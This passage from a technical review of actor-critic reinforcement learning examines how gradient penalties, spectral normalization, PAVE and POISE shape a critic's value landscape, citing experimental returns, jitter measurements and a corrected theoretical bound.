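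The rest of the loss trains the critic $f$ against an auxiliary network $g$. Both networks predict the critic's bootstrapped target, and the loss is the critic's squared error minus the auxiliary network's. Even a perfect critic has some squared error, since rewards and next states are random. With a good enough auxiliary network, the subtraction removes this unavoidable error and leaves the critic's squared deviation from the average target.

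The theory needs two main assumptions. The first is that the true action values of all policies are smooth, and that one step of bootstrapping from any critic the network can represent gives a similarly smooth function. The smoothness index $\beta$, which must exceed 2, roughly counts how many well-behaved derivatives a function has. The second assumption is that the data cover every region of states and actions. To collect each transition, the program resets the environment to a random state and action, runs the current actor for a random number of steps, and records only the last transition. This gives each region at least $1-\gamma$ times the density it would have under even coverage.

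Under these assumptions, the mean squared errors shrink with $n$ at the rates

$$\text{value: } n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},\qquad \text{action gradient: } n^{-2(\beta-1)/(2\beta+d)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of state and action dimensions together. Both match the best exponents known from classical statistics for estimating a function of this smoothness and its derivative.

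The rates get very slow as dimensions are added. With $\beta=3$, halving the typical error in the slope takes 16 times as much data when there is one state dimension and one action dimension, and about 23,000 times as much when there are 17 state and six action dimensions, as in HalfCheetah. Halving the error in the value takes about 6 times as much data in the first case and about 800 times as much in the second.

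These are average errors over the whole space, so they don't rule out a narrow spurious peak at the action the actor chooses. The higher-order penalty is much more sensitive to such a peak, though. In six dimensions, the worked example's bump adds about 3.5 to the average squared third derivatives, summed over the components, but only 0.000006 to the average squared first derivatives. However, a program has to estimate that average from random points, and only about one point in 12 million falls within 0.1 of the bump's centre. The theory therefore requires a number of points that can grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

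Huang and colleagues analyze how the critic's errors affect the real return. Their actor takes noisy steps up the critic's slope, which lets it eventually leave a local maximum, and they gradually reduce the noise as the number of transitions $n$ grows. If the landscape may have several peaks, their bound on the gap to the best return shrinks only about as fast as $(1+\log\log n)/\log n$, which falls by 40% between a million transitions and a trillion. The bound shrinks much faster if every landscape has a single, well-curved peak, but then there are no false maxima for the actor to get stuck on.

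The experiments use only first derivatives, so they don't test the higher-order penalty. In a small task with two good actions in each state, the method earned 2.68 on average, compared with 1.55 for random actions and 1.25 for a quadratic critic. The selected penalty weight was the smallest of the three candidates, and the experiments didn't include a comparison without the penalty. On recorded medium Hopper data, the neural critic predicted returns best, with an error of 0.34 compared with 0.41 for a quadratic critic, but the quadratic critic's policy earned more.

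### Real peaks and the choice of weight

Like smoothing, gradient penalties flatten real peaks as well as spurious ones. Suppose the bump in the worked example is real, the data cover the action range evenly, and the critic's loss includes a plain squared slope penalty with a weight of 0.1. If the critic can only rescale the bump, the height that minimizes the loss is a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda/(2w^2)}$$

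of the true one, where $w$ is the bump's width. For a width of 0.05 this is 5%, so the penalty almost erases a real peak despite plenty of data on it. A bump 0.3 wide keeps 64% of its height. Huang and colleagues' theory avoids the conflict by assuming that the true values are smooth. Fisher-BRC avoids part of it, because a narrow peak that matches the density of the recorded actions needs no slope in the offset.

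The right weight can also depend on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, the critic's values and slopes should grow tenfold. A plain squared slope penalty and the squared error against the targets then both grow a hundredfold, so their balance stays the same. Gao and colleagues' fixed threshold changes this balance. In the worked example, the true slope exceeds 1 across half of the action range, but across 95% of it when the rewards are ten times as large. If the rewards are ten times smaller, the steepest part of the false bump has a slope of only 1.1, and the penalty there is 100 times weaker relative to the rest of the loss.

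The log-density in Fisher-BRC does not scale with the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by ten makes its pull toward the data a tenth as strong relative to the critic's slopes.

*POISE* (2026) measures this sensitivity for penalties on the critic's shape that are meant to smooth a robot's movements. One of these penalties, PAVE, has a fixed margin for the action curvature. When rewards on a lunar-landing task were multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10, a measure of action jerkiness ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 under PAVE, but only from 0.18 to 0.27 under *POISE*'s own penalty, which grows with the square of the reward scale, as the critic's main loss does.

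A gradient penalty can also make the actor's target less stable if it flattens the peak. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) bounds how far the greedy action can move when the state changes slightly, and the bound grows as the curvature at the peak shrinks.

Kostrikov and colleagues mention a hard limit through spectral normalization as an alternative to a penalty, but leave it for later work. A hard limit also needs a suitable size. Gao and colleagues compared penalty weights by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which a program confined to a fixed dataset can't do.

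## Spectral normalization: bounding the slope of the whole critic

Spectral normalization caps a critic's slope by rescaling its weights, so it needs no extra loss term and no sample actions at which to measure the slope. The cap holds everywhere, including far from the data, but only if every layer is capped, and most successful applications leave some layers out.

### From one layer to the whole network

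A network layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant. The largest singular value of the matrix, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, is the largest factor by which this multiplication can lengthen an input. If it is 3, two inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.3. The usual operation between layers, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never enlarges a difference. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a network with $n$ layers therefore satisfies

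$$K\le\sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\sigma_{\max}(W_2)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(W_n).$$

Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its largest singular value, which makes every factor 1 and caps $K$ at 1. Computing this value exactly at every update would be slow, so programs estimate it by power iteration. This method keeps a vector for each layer, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescales it to length 1. The vector gradually turns toward the direction that $W$ stretches most. One round per update is enough because the weights change slowly.

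The product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Take a critic with one state dimension, one action dimension and two layers:

$$Q(s,a)=0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10s)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1a).$$

For positive $s$ and $a$ this equals $s+a$, whose steepest slope is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. But the largest singular value of each layer is about 10, so their product is about 100. The first layer stretches the state most and the second stretches the action most, so no single input gets both large stretches. Normalizing both layers turns the critic into $0.01s+0.01a$, which is a hundred times flatter, although dividing the original critic by 1.41 would have met the cap. Training can recover some of the lost slope by rearranging the weights. The steepest critic of this form under the cap is about $0.71(s+a)$.

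The cap applies to the state and the action together:

$$\|\nabla_sQ\|^2+\|\nabla_aQ\|^2\le K^2.$$

If a robot is about to fall, a small change in a joint angle may change the return a lot. Suppose an accurate critic needs a slope of 10 with respect to that angle. The cap must then be at least 10, which also allows an action slope of 10 in states where the joint angle matters less. The false bump in the worked example has a steepest slope of about 11, so a cap of 10 would barely flatten it. A penalty on the action gradient alone doesn't have this problem.

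### Deeper critics and exploding gradients

Spectral normalization comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator learns to produce images by following the gradient of a discriminator that scores them. An actor learns from its critic's gradient in much the same way. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) used this parallel in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* to explain why larger networks, which help in most of machine learning, often fail in actor-critic training.

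The agents learned to control simulated bodies from camera images. The standard actor and critic each had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The deeper version used four blocks in the critic and two in the actor, with layer normalization and skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. The table gives the scores of a DDPG agent after 500,000 frames, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Standard network | Deeper network | Deeper network with spectral normalization |
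|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker, walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher, easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

On a task where the deeper network failed, its loss on the replay buffer rose far above the smaller network's. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause, because an overfitted critic should have a low loss on its own replay buffer. The weight gradients of both the actor and the critic also grew during training, with large spikes in the actor's. Spectral normalization kept these gradients stable.

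With an agent based on soft actor-critic, the normalized deeper network averaged 782 over 15 tasks and the standard one averaged 641. Part of that gap comes from weak runs of the standard agent. Bjorck and colleagues also list scores they got from the standard agent's creators, which average 752, though some are based on fewer runs.

These experiments show that normalization can help a deep network learn when it otherwise learns almost nothing, but they are much weaker evidence about the critic's shape. The actor's weight gradient is the product of the action gradient and the actor's sensitivity to its own weights. Either factor could have exploded, and Bjorck and colleagues normalized both the actor and the critic, so their results don't show which one did. The critic's slopes can also grow simply because its values grow.

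Their critic also had no fixed cap on its slope. They left the first and last layers unnormalized because the critic may need to output very large values. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, values can reach 100, and a network whose slope is capped at 1 can produce a difference of 100 only between inputs at least 100 apart. But training can make the two unnormalized layers arbitrarily steep. A block with normalized weights can also double the slope if it has a skip connection, and layer normalization can steepen it further where the layer's inputs are nearly equal to one another.

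### A smoother critic or a different step size?

Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that spectral normalization helps mainly by changing the size and direction of the weight updates. They worked with DQN, an algorithm for video games that outputs one value for each possible button press. Normalizing only the layer before the output raised its mean score on 54 Atari games from 358% to 720% of a human player's, and its median from 119% to 178%.

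Their explanation depends on Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $v$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $q$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. Normalizing a layer with largest singular value $\rho$ divides the gradients by roughly $\rho$. Without $\epsilon$ this would cancel out. With it, the update becomes

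$$\eta\,\frac{v/\rho}{\sqrt q/\rho+\epsilon}=\eta\,\frac{v}{\sqrt q+\rho\,\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In effect, normalization multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\rho$. Gogianu and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.0003125. If a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and $\rho$ rises from 1 to 10, its step falls from $0.76\eta$ to $0.24\eta$. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 slows much less, from $0.97\eta$ to $0.76\eta$. As $\rho$ grows during training, the updates shrink and depend more on the size of each gradient.

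To test this, they divided the gradients by $\rho$ before passing them to Adam and left the network itself unnormalized, so its slopes had no limit. On simplified Atari games, this gave the full benefit of spectral normalization. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $\rho$ worked too. Both changes also helped when $\rho$ was computed from the singular values of all the hidden layers, whereas normalizing all those layers prevented learning. With RMSProp, an older optimizer, spectral normalization raised DQN's mean Atari score only from 357% to 375%.

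Gogianu and colleagues found that a network's smoothness only weakly predicted its score. They trained 2,400 agents with twelve network sizes and measured each network's steepest slope with respect to the state. Networks with one or two normalized layers were often steeper than unnormalized ones but still scored better. Across four games, the rank correlation between steepness and score ranged from −0.13 to −0.45. A gradient penalty, which targets smoothness directly, usually hurt performance and at best made no difference.

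A higher return after spectral normalization is therefore weak evidence that the original critic had false peaks. Normalization also helped DQN, which chooses from a list of actions and so has no action gradient to exploit. In *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022) normalized a critic that estimates the value of the state alone, which clearly helped teams of agents in two of three difficult StarCraft II battles with sparse rewards. The thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) extends the optimization account to GANs, where spectral normalization also interacts with the optimizer's settings.

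Bjorck and colleagues reply that their setting is fundamentally different, because their actor takes its gradient through the critic. The part of the explanation that involves $\epsilon$ does transfer poorly to their main experiments. They set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, so raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 changes the step of a weight with a gradient of 0.001 by less than 0.01%. But learning still slows as the raw weights grow, because a change of $\Delta W$ in the raw weights changes the normalized weights by only about $\Delta W/\rho$.

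Dividing only the gradients by $\rho$ in a deep DDPG critic would help to settle whether spectral normalization improves returns by smoothing the critic. If returns recovered while the action gradients stayed steep, smoothness could not be the reason.

### Limiting the slope of a learned reward

In imitation learning, the peaks may come from the reward itself. The program has recordings of an expert but no reward, so it trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to output a number near 1 for the expert's actions and near 0 for its own. It then trains an actor and critic with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies a version of this method based on DDPG, which trains on stored experience.

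A discriminator that memorizes the expert's recordings produces a reward with narrow peaks at the recorded states and actions. Blondé and colleagues describe how bootstrapping could carry these peaks into the critic, causing the actor to overfit to them. Averaging rewards over a whole episode would instead dilute the peaks. The critic may be accurate for the reward it receives, so smoothing the critic alone would leave the source of the problem, the peaked reward, unchanged.

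They therefore added a penalty to the discriminator's loss,

$$10\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{s,a}D(s,a)\|-1\big)^2\Big],$$

at random points on the lines between the expert's data and the program's own. They tested it on up to six simulated robot tasks, with ten expert recordings and five runs per method. Without the penalty, the program earned almost nothing on all but the easiest task. Spectral normalization of the discriminator helped slightly, and adding random noise to the expert's labels helped more, but both together still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, the program came close to the expert's return.

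All these versions already used TD3's target noise and its minimum of two critics, and the noise was not enough here. Blondé and colleagues argue that the noise is equivalent to a penalty of $\sigma^2\|\nabla_aQ\|^2$ on the critic. But their derivation adds noise to the input of the network being fitted, while TD3 adds it inside a target that the update treats as fixed, so the equivalence may not hold for TD3.

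The penalty mattered much less in an on-policy version, which learns only from fresh data. It reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah. Blondé and colleagues see this as support for their view that bootstrapping is the bottleneck. But the on-policy actor also doesn't follow an action gradient, so exploited peaks could explain the difference equally well.

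They also tried applying the penalty at noisy copies of the expert's data, which worked less well than applying it along the connecting lines. The noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2 in every dimension, so few of the noisy points would have landed near an expert action. The result is therefore at most weak evidence against narrow peaks at the expert's actions.

The rest of the paper asks how a smooth reward affects the true action value. The theorem assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic and differentiable and that the reward's slope never exceeds $\delta$. Let $A$ bound the size of the next state's derivatives with respect to the present state and action, and let $B$ bound the size of the policy's derivatives with respect to the state. With $C=A^2\max(1,B^2)$ and $\gamma^2C<1$, the paper states that

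$$\|\nabla_{s,a}Q^{\mu}(s,a)\|\le\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}}.$$

This constant is too small. Suppose the state never changes, the reward is $\delta s$ and the policy always outputs the same action. Then $A=1$, $B=0$ and $C=1$, and for $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem's upper bound on the slope is about $7.1\delta$. But the value is $\delta s/(1-\gamma)$, so its slope is $100\delta$. The proof bounds the squared length of a sum of gradients by the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the gradients point the same way.

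Adding the lengths themselves gives a correct version. If $\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}<1$, then

$$\|\nabla_{s,a}Q^{\mu}(s,a)\|\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2}},$$

which is exactly $100\delta$ in the example. The main idea survives: a smooth reward gives a smooth value, under the same kind of condition as in the corrected version of Gao and colleagues' bound.

That condition is hard to meet. Blondé and colleagues measure derivatives with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Hopper's state has 11 numbers. If each barely changes in one short time step, the derivatives have a norm of about $\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$, so $\gamma^2C$ is about 11 and the bound for endless tasks doesn't apply. For episodes of limited length, the paper gives another bound, which grows exponentially with the remaining time when $\gamma^2C$ exceeds 1. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding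 variations". They also note that the theorem describes the true value for the learned reward, and applies to the critic only as far as the critic is accurate.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for regularizing the reward. But a gradient penalty may not be the only way to do that. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In that study, gradient penalties and spectral normalization were always among the best methods, but dropout and weight decay could often match them.

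### Where normalization hurts, and newer alternatives

Normalizing too many layers can leave a critic unable to represent the values it needs. In Gogianu and colleagues' tests, normalizing more than half the layers of a five-layer network reduced performance, but raising the cap on each layer restored good results even when every layer was normalized. They point out that accurate values needn't be smooth. For example, the same movement in Pong can be harmless at one moment and lose the point at the next.

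The effect can also reverse when only the data collection changes. In *ReLU to the Rescue*, Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained robots with an on-policy algorithm whose critic estimates the value of the state alone. Spectral normalization helped with a single simulation, especially on Humanoid and Ant, but hurt with 2,048 simulations in parallel. They then fixed the amount of data per update at 2,048 steps and varied the number of simulations that supplied it. The normalized version got worse as that number rose, while the ordinary version tended to improve. The tasks were the same throughout, so the reversal seems more likely to come from an effect on optimization than from a mismatch between the cap and the steepness of the true values.

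Newer work on large critics often controls the size of weights and signals without spectral normalization. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, a network that keeps both at a fixed length. SimbaV2 builds on soft actor-critic and benefited from larger models and more computation across 57 control tasks. It is designed to stabilize optimization, and fixed lengths limit the critic's slope only loosely. For example, a matrix with 512 identical rows of length 1 can stretch an input by a factor of $\sqrt{512}\approx23$.

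*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales the action gradient to length 1 before the actor uses it, without changing the critic's own slope. The gradient's size had varied so much between states that it slowed learning. Rescaling prevents a steep critic from causing huge updates, but it keeps the gradient's direction. In the worked example, the slope of 8.60 on the side of the false bump would shrink to 1 and still lead the actor to the false peak.

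## PAVE and POISE: measuring the shape of trained critics

Returns give only indirect evidence of a critic's shape, but the 2026 papers introducing PAVE and POISE directly measure how trained critics curve around the actor's actions. Both methods aim to reduce jitter, rapid back-and-forth in a policy's motor commands that wastes energy and wears out robots. Lee, Kwak and colleagues introduced PAVE (policy-aware value-field equalization) in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, where they trace jitter to the critic. If the critic's peak moves far from one state to the next, so do the actions of an actor that follows it. *POISE* builds on this idea with a different penalty and more detailed measurements.

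### Why a flat peak moves easily

At the top of a smooth peak inside the action range, the action gradient is zero. When the state changes slightly, the peak moves to wherever the gradient is zero again. Write $a^*(s)$ for the position of the peak. Differentiating the condition $\nabla_aQ(s,a^*(s))=0$ with respect to the state gives

$$\nabla^2_{sa}Q+\nabla^2_{aa}Q\;\nabla_sa^*=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_sa^*=-\big(\nabla^2_{aa}Q\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{sa}Q.$$

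The matrix $\nabla^2_{sa}Q$ contains the rates at which the action gradient changes with the state, and $\nabla^2_{aa}Q$ contains the action curvatures. If the size of the first never exceeds $M$, and the peak curves downward by at least $m$ in every direction, then

$$\|\nabla_sa^*\|\le\frac{M}{m}.$$

The true hill $1-a^2$ from the worked example has a curvature of 2. If the critic's slope differs by 0.1 between two neighbouring states, the peak moves by $0.1/2=0.05$. If a penalty flattens the hill to a curvature of 0.2 but leaves the slope difference unchanged, the peak moves by 0.5, a quarter of the action range. Flattening a landscape can therefore make the greedy action less stable, but not if the slope difference shrinks in proportion. Dividing the whole critic by ten, for example, divides both the curvature and the slope difference by ten, so the peak still moves by 0.05.

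The bound follows a single peak and ignores jumps from one peak to another. Consider

$$Q(s,a)=-\left(a^2-\tfrac14\right)^2+0.1\,s\,a.$$

Near $s=0$ this has peaks close to −0.5 and 0.5, each with a curvature of about 2, so each moves by only about 0.05 per unit of state. But the higher peak switches from the left one to the right one as $s$ increases through zero, so the greedy action jumps by a full unit. Lee, Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs a unique maximum.

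Neither kind of movement implies a spurious peak, because even a perfect critic's greedy action will jump between two actions that are almost equally good. A spurious peak can also exist without causing jitter, for example if it stays at 0.596 in every state.

### PAVE's three loss terms

PAVE leaves the actor's update unchanged and adds three terms to the critic's loss, averaged over recorded transitions:

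$$\lambda_1\|\nabla_aQ(s+\epsilon,a)-\nabla_aQ(s,a)\|^2+\lambda_2\|\nabla_aQ(s',a)-\nabla_aQ(s,a)\|^2+\lambda_3\max\!\big(0,\;v^\top\nabla^2_{aa}Q(s,a)\,v+1\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small random change to the state, $s'$ is the next state, and $v$ is a random vector of 1s and −1s. The terms weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reduce $M$ by penalizing changes in the action gradient between nearby states. The last term keeps $m$ from vanishing by penalizing the critic wherever it doesn't curve downward enough along $v$.

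On average, the last term measures only the sum of the curvatures along the action components. Suppose the critic curves downward by 3 along one component and upward by 2 along another, with no interaction between them. Then $v^\top\nabla^2_{aa}Q\,v$ is always −1 and the penalty is zero, although the critic has a saddle there instead of a peak.

A landscape that curved downward at every action would have only one peak, so the curvature term pushes the critic toward a single peak. NAF and PICNN impose this shape outright, and it failed on the task with two rewarded regions. The curvature term is less strict, but it acts on real valleys between real peaks as well as on false valleys. Neither paper tests its method on restricted tasks like those of Jain and colleagues, where several peaks are real.

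Lee, Kwak and colleagues tested the prediction that lowering $M$ alone can backfire, and saw this in only one of two sets of runs. In that set, on Walker2d, TD3 with only the two gradient terms had a higher jitter score than ordinary TD3, 2.10 against 1.83, and adding the curvature term lowered it to 1.48. In the other set, run on different hardware, the two gradient terms alone lowered the score from 1.99 to 1.50, and adding the curvature term helped further.

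### How often the actor's action lies on a peak

Lee, Kwak and colleagues replaced TD3's usual ReLU units with a smooth alternative, SiLU, so that they could measure the critic's curvature. ReLU units make a critic piecewise linear, with zero curvature almost everywhere. They then trained five agents per task, ran ten episodes with each, and checked whether the critic curved downward in every direction at the states and actions the agent visited.

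Ordinary critics met this condition in every visited state on Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, but in 14% to 47% of visited states on the other five tasks. Their lowest rates were on Walker2d (14%), Ant (17%) and Hopper (26%). PAVE's critics met it in 64% to 100%. PAVE also cut the largest value of $M$ found along the trajectories from 8,831 to 934 on Hopper and from 1,923 to 643 on Walker2d, but on Reacher $M$ rose from 16 to 26.

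*POISE* repeated the check with newly trained critics. It also climbed each critic from the actor's action to a nearby maximum and recorded the distance between the two.

| Task | Downward-curved: ordinary | PAVE | POISE | Distance to peak: ordinary | PAVE | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 40% | 75% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Pendulum | 69% | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
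| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 25% | 80% | 92% | 1.07 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Walker2d | 18% | 37% | 100% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| Ant | 18% | 68% | 100% | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The two papers' figures for ordinary critics agree well, except on Pendulum. PAVE's effect on Walker2d was weaker the second time, at 37% instead of 64%.

The percentage doesn't measure whether a critic is right. An accurate critic can have a low percentage because, in states where more torque is always better, the true value has no interior peak and the best action lies at the limit. Lee, Kwak and colleagues remark that actions rarely reach the limits in practice, but in the later measurements between 24% and 32% of ordinary TD3's actions on Lunar Lander, Pendulum, Hopper and Walker2d were within 0.05 of a limit. False peaks can also raise the percentage. The false bump in the worked example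 has a curvature of about −320 at its top, so it easily passes the test.

The Ant measurements mostly do not fit the picture of an actor sitting on a narrow false peak. Such an actor would be very close to the top, where the critic curves sharply downward. The ordinary critic did not curve downward in 82% of visited states. Only about 3% of action components were near a limit, so even if each of Ant's eight components reached its limit in different states, limits would account for little more than a quarter of the states. The trained actor was therefore neither on an interior peak nor at a limit in over half of them. Its distance from the peak, 1.22, is also far larger than the width of the bumps people usually have in mind.

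So the typical problem at the end of training on these tasks seems to be that the actor hasn't reached the critic's maximum, whether that maximum is real or spurious. This is unsurprising, since the actor uses the same weights for every state and the critic keeps changing. False peaks could still be a problem in the minority of states where the actor is near the maximum, and the actor may also have been following a false slope toward a peak it never reached.

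### Ridges and a jumping greedy action

PAVE penalizes changes in the slope and a lack of curvature separately. *POISE* combines them. Let $B=-\nabla^2_{aa}Q$ be the downward curvature at the old peak, and let $u$ be the change in the action gradient there when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. For a small change of state,

$$\Delta a^*\approx B^{-1}u,\qquad Q(s',a^*(s'))-Q(s',a^*(s))\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top B^{-1}u.$$

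The left-hand formula estimates how far the peak moves, and the right-hand one estimates how much critic value the actor would lose by keeping its old action. If the slope changes by 0.1, a peak with curvature 2 moves by 0.05, and keeping the old action loses 0.0025. A peak with curvature 0.2 moves by 0.5, ten times as far, but keeping the old action still loses only 0.025. An actor that follows a flat peak therefore moves a long way for very little gain in value.

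The distinction matters most when a peak is much flatter in some directions than in others. Where ordinary critics curved downward, the strongest curvature was typically 8 times the weakest on Hopper, 27 times on Walker2d and 16 times on Ant. On Walker2d, the same change in slope could therefore move the peak 27 times as far in one direction as in another, yet PAVE's gradient terms penalize the change equally in both directions.

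POISE's loss is

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_T^\top|B|^{-1}u_T+u_S^\top|B|^{-1}u_S\big],$$

evaluated at recorded actions. The slope change $u_T$ comes from moving to the recorded next state, and $u_S$ from a step of the same size with randomly flipped signs. The factor $\kappa$ is the critic's average absolute curvature. Since recorded actions often lie where the critic curves upward, $|B|$ replaces each curvature by its absolute value, with a minimum of $0.1\kappa$ so that the inverse can't blow up.

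Training can reduce this loss by making the slope vary less between states or by making the critic curve more sharply downward. The second change turned out to be essential. Blocking the part of the update that changes the curvature raised jitter above its ordinary level on Lunar Lander (from 1.58 to 1.90) and Hopper (from 2.65 to 3.05) and lowered it only slightly on Walker2d (from 1.82 to 1.70).

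*POISE* plotted the critics along a line through the action space at each step of a test episode. The line passed through the executed action in the direction in which the actor's outputs varied most, and the grid point with the highest value, out of 121 on the line, served as the greedy action. The ordinary critic had several ridges, and its greedy action jumped between them. On Hopper, the greedy action moved by an average of 0.48 per step with the ordinary critic, 0.21 with PAVE and 0.13 with POISE, whose critic had a single ridge. On Walker2d, POISE reduced the movement 4.7-fold.

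With the ordinary critic, the correlation between the executed action and the greedy one was 0.62 on Hopper and 0.87 on Walker2d, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 under POISE. An ordinary actor evidently doesn't follow every jump in the greedy action.

These are slices, so some of the ridges may be connected through Hopper's other two action dimensions, and the slice moves whenever the actor changes. The plot also doesn't include true values. A walking robot may well have several good ways to place its next step, and if so, an accurate critic would have several ridges too.

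Flat peaks also explain less of the jitter in ordinary policies than the theory might suggest. The theory approximates the peak's movement between consecutive states by dividing the change in the critic's slope by its curvature. The experimenters compared the actor's movement with this prediction and with the change in slope alone. Across 150 critics trained without POISE, the change in slope alone had the higher average rank correlation, 0.64 against 0.60, so dividing by the curvature made the prediction slightly worse. The approximation assumes an interior peak that curves downward and persists from one state to the next. Ordinary critics met all these conditions in at most 25% of states on five of the tasks, and in almost none on Walker2d. Where the conditions held on critics trained with POISE, the formula predicted the peak's movement with a typical error of 0.4% to 19% on five tasks.

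### Smoother critics, similar returns

If ridges and missing peaks were greatly reducing ordinary TD3's reward, removing them should raise returns. The next table shows five-run averages from *POISE*. The jitter score adds up the oscillations in the actions, weighting fast ones more heavily, and is zero for a constant action.

| Task | Return: ordinary | PAVE | POISE | Jitter: ordinary | PAVE | POISE |
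|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 214 | 252 | 240 | 1.58 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Pendulum | −154.5 | −153.6 | −154.4 | 1.90 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Reacher | −3.36 | −3.57 | −3.36 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Hopper | 3,595 | 2,840 | 3,208 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 4,596 | 5,501 | 4,503 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Ant | 4,856 | 5,583 | 5,559 | 2.16 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

POISE cut jitter by a factor of 5.9 on average and PAVE by 2.2. POISE's effect on return was clearly different from zero only on Ant, where return rose by 14%, and Hopper, where it fell by 11%. The Hopper result reversed on five further training seeds, where POISE earned 3,504 and ordinary TD3 earned 2,692. However, the experimenters chose POISE's weight for each task using the runs in the table. With a single weight for all tasks, its return on Hopper was 26% below ordinary TD3's.

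PAVE raised the return on Walker2d by about 730 in its own paper and by about 900 in these runs, so the gain looks real. But in these runs, its critics curved downward in only 37% of visited states, and the actor was nearly as far from the peak as with an ordinary critic. POISE almost completely fixed both problems but didn't raise the return. PAVE's gain therefore can't be explained simply by a better-shaped peak at the actor's action.

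The effect on returns is modest except on Humanoid. In Lee, Kwak and colleagues' setup, ordinary TD3 failed to learn that task and reached a return of 309, while PAVE reached 2,894. They did not measure curvature there, so the gain could come from better-shaped peaks, steadier gradients early in training, or some other effect of the extra terms on the network.

PAVE's sensitivity to reward scale comes from the fixed margin in its curvature term. If every reward grows by a factor $c$, the main loss and PAVE's two gradient terms grow by $c^2$, but the curvature term becomes

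$$c\,\max\!\big(0,\;v^\top\nabla^2_{aa}Q\,v+1/c\big),$$

where $Q$ is the critic before scaling. With rewards ten times as large, the term demands only a tenth of the original curvature and has a tenth of its former weight relative to the main loss. This fits the measurements on Lunar Lander, where PAVE's policies jittered more as the rewards grew.

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies POISE's loss by exactly $c^2$, since $u$, $B$ and $\kappa$ are all multiplied by $c$. POISE's returns on Lunar Lander still changed, from 183 with rewards a tenth as large to 240 with rewards ten times as large, while PAVE's stayed between 244 and 255. Training can depend on the reward scale even when the loss scales correctly, because other parts of training, such as the networks' initial outputs, stay the same size.

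### Spectral normalization and gradient penalties on the same tasks

Lee, Kwak and colleagues also compared PAVE with spectral normalization and a plain penalty on the squared action gradient, two general ways of smoothing a critic.

| Method | Lunar Lander: return | Jitter | Downward-curved | Walker2d: return | Jitter | Downward-curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 228 | 1.81 | 35% | 4,834 | 1.99 | 14% |
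| Spectral normalization | −970 | 0.00 | 40% | 14 | 0.00 | 18% |
| Gradient penalty | 202 | 2.18 | 37% | 5,011 | 1.66 | 15% |
| PAVE | 264 | 0.54 | 84% | 5,563 | 1.27 | 64% |

With spectral normalization, the policy collapsed, and it got a perfect jitter score only because its actions hardly changed. On Lunar Lander, the largest value of $M$ dropped from 990 to 0.1, so the normalized critic's action gradient barely varied from state to state.

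The gradient penalty barely changed the share of states with downward curvature. As its weight rose from 0.01 to 1, jitter increased from 2.12 to 3.30 on Lunar Lander and from 1.66 to 2.28 on Walker2d, and a weight of 10 made the Walker2d policy collapse. The bound predicts this increase in jitter if the penalty flattens peaks more than it steadies the slope. But the paper reports only the percentage of states with downward curvature, not how strong that curvature was, so it doesn't confirm that the peaks became flatter.

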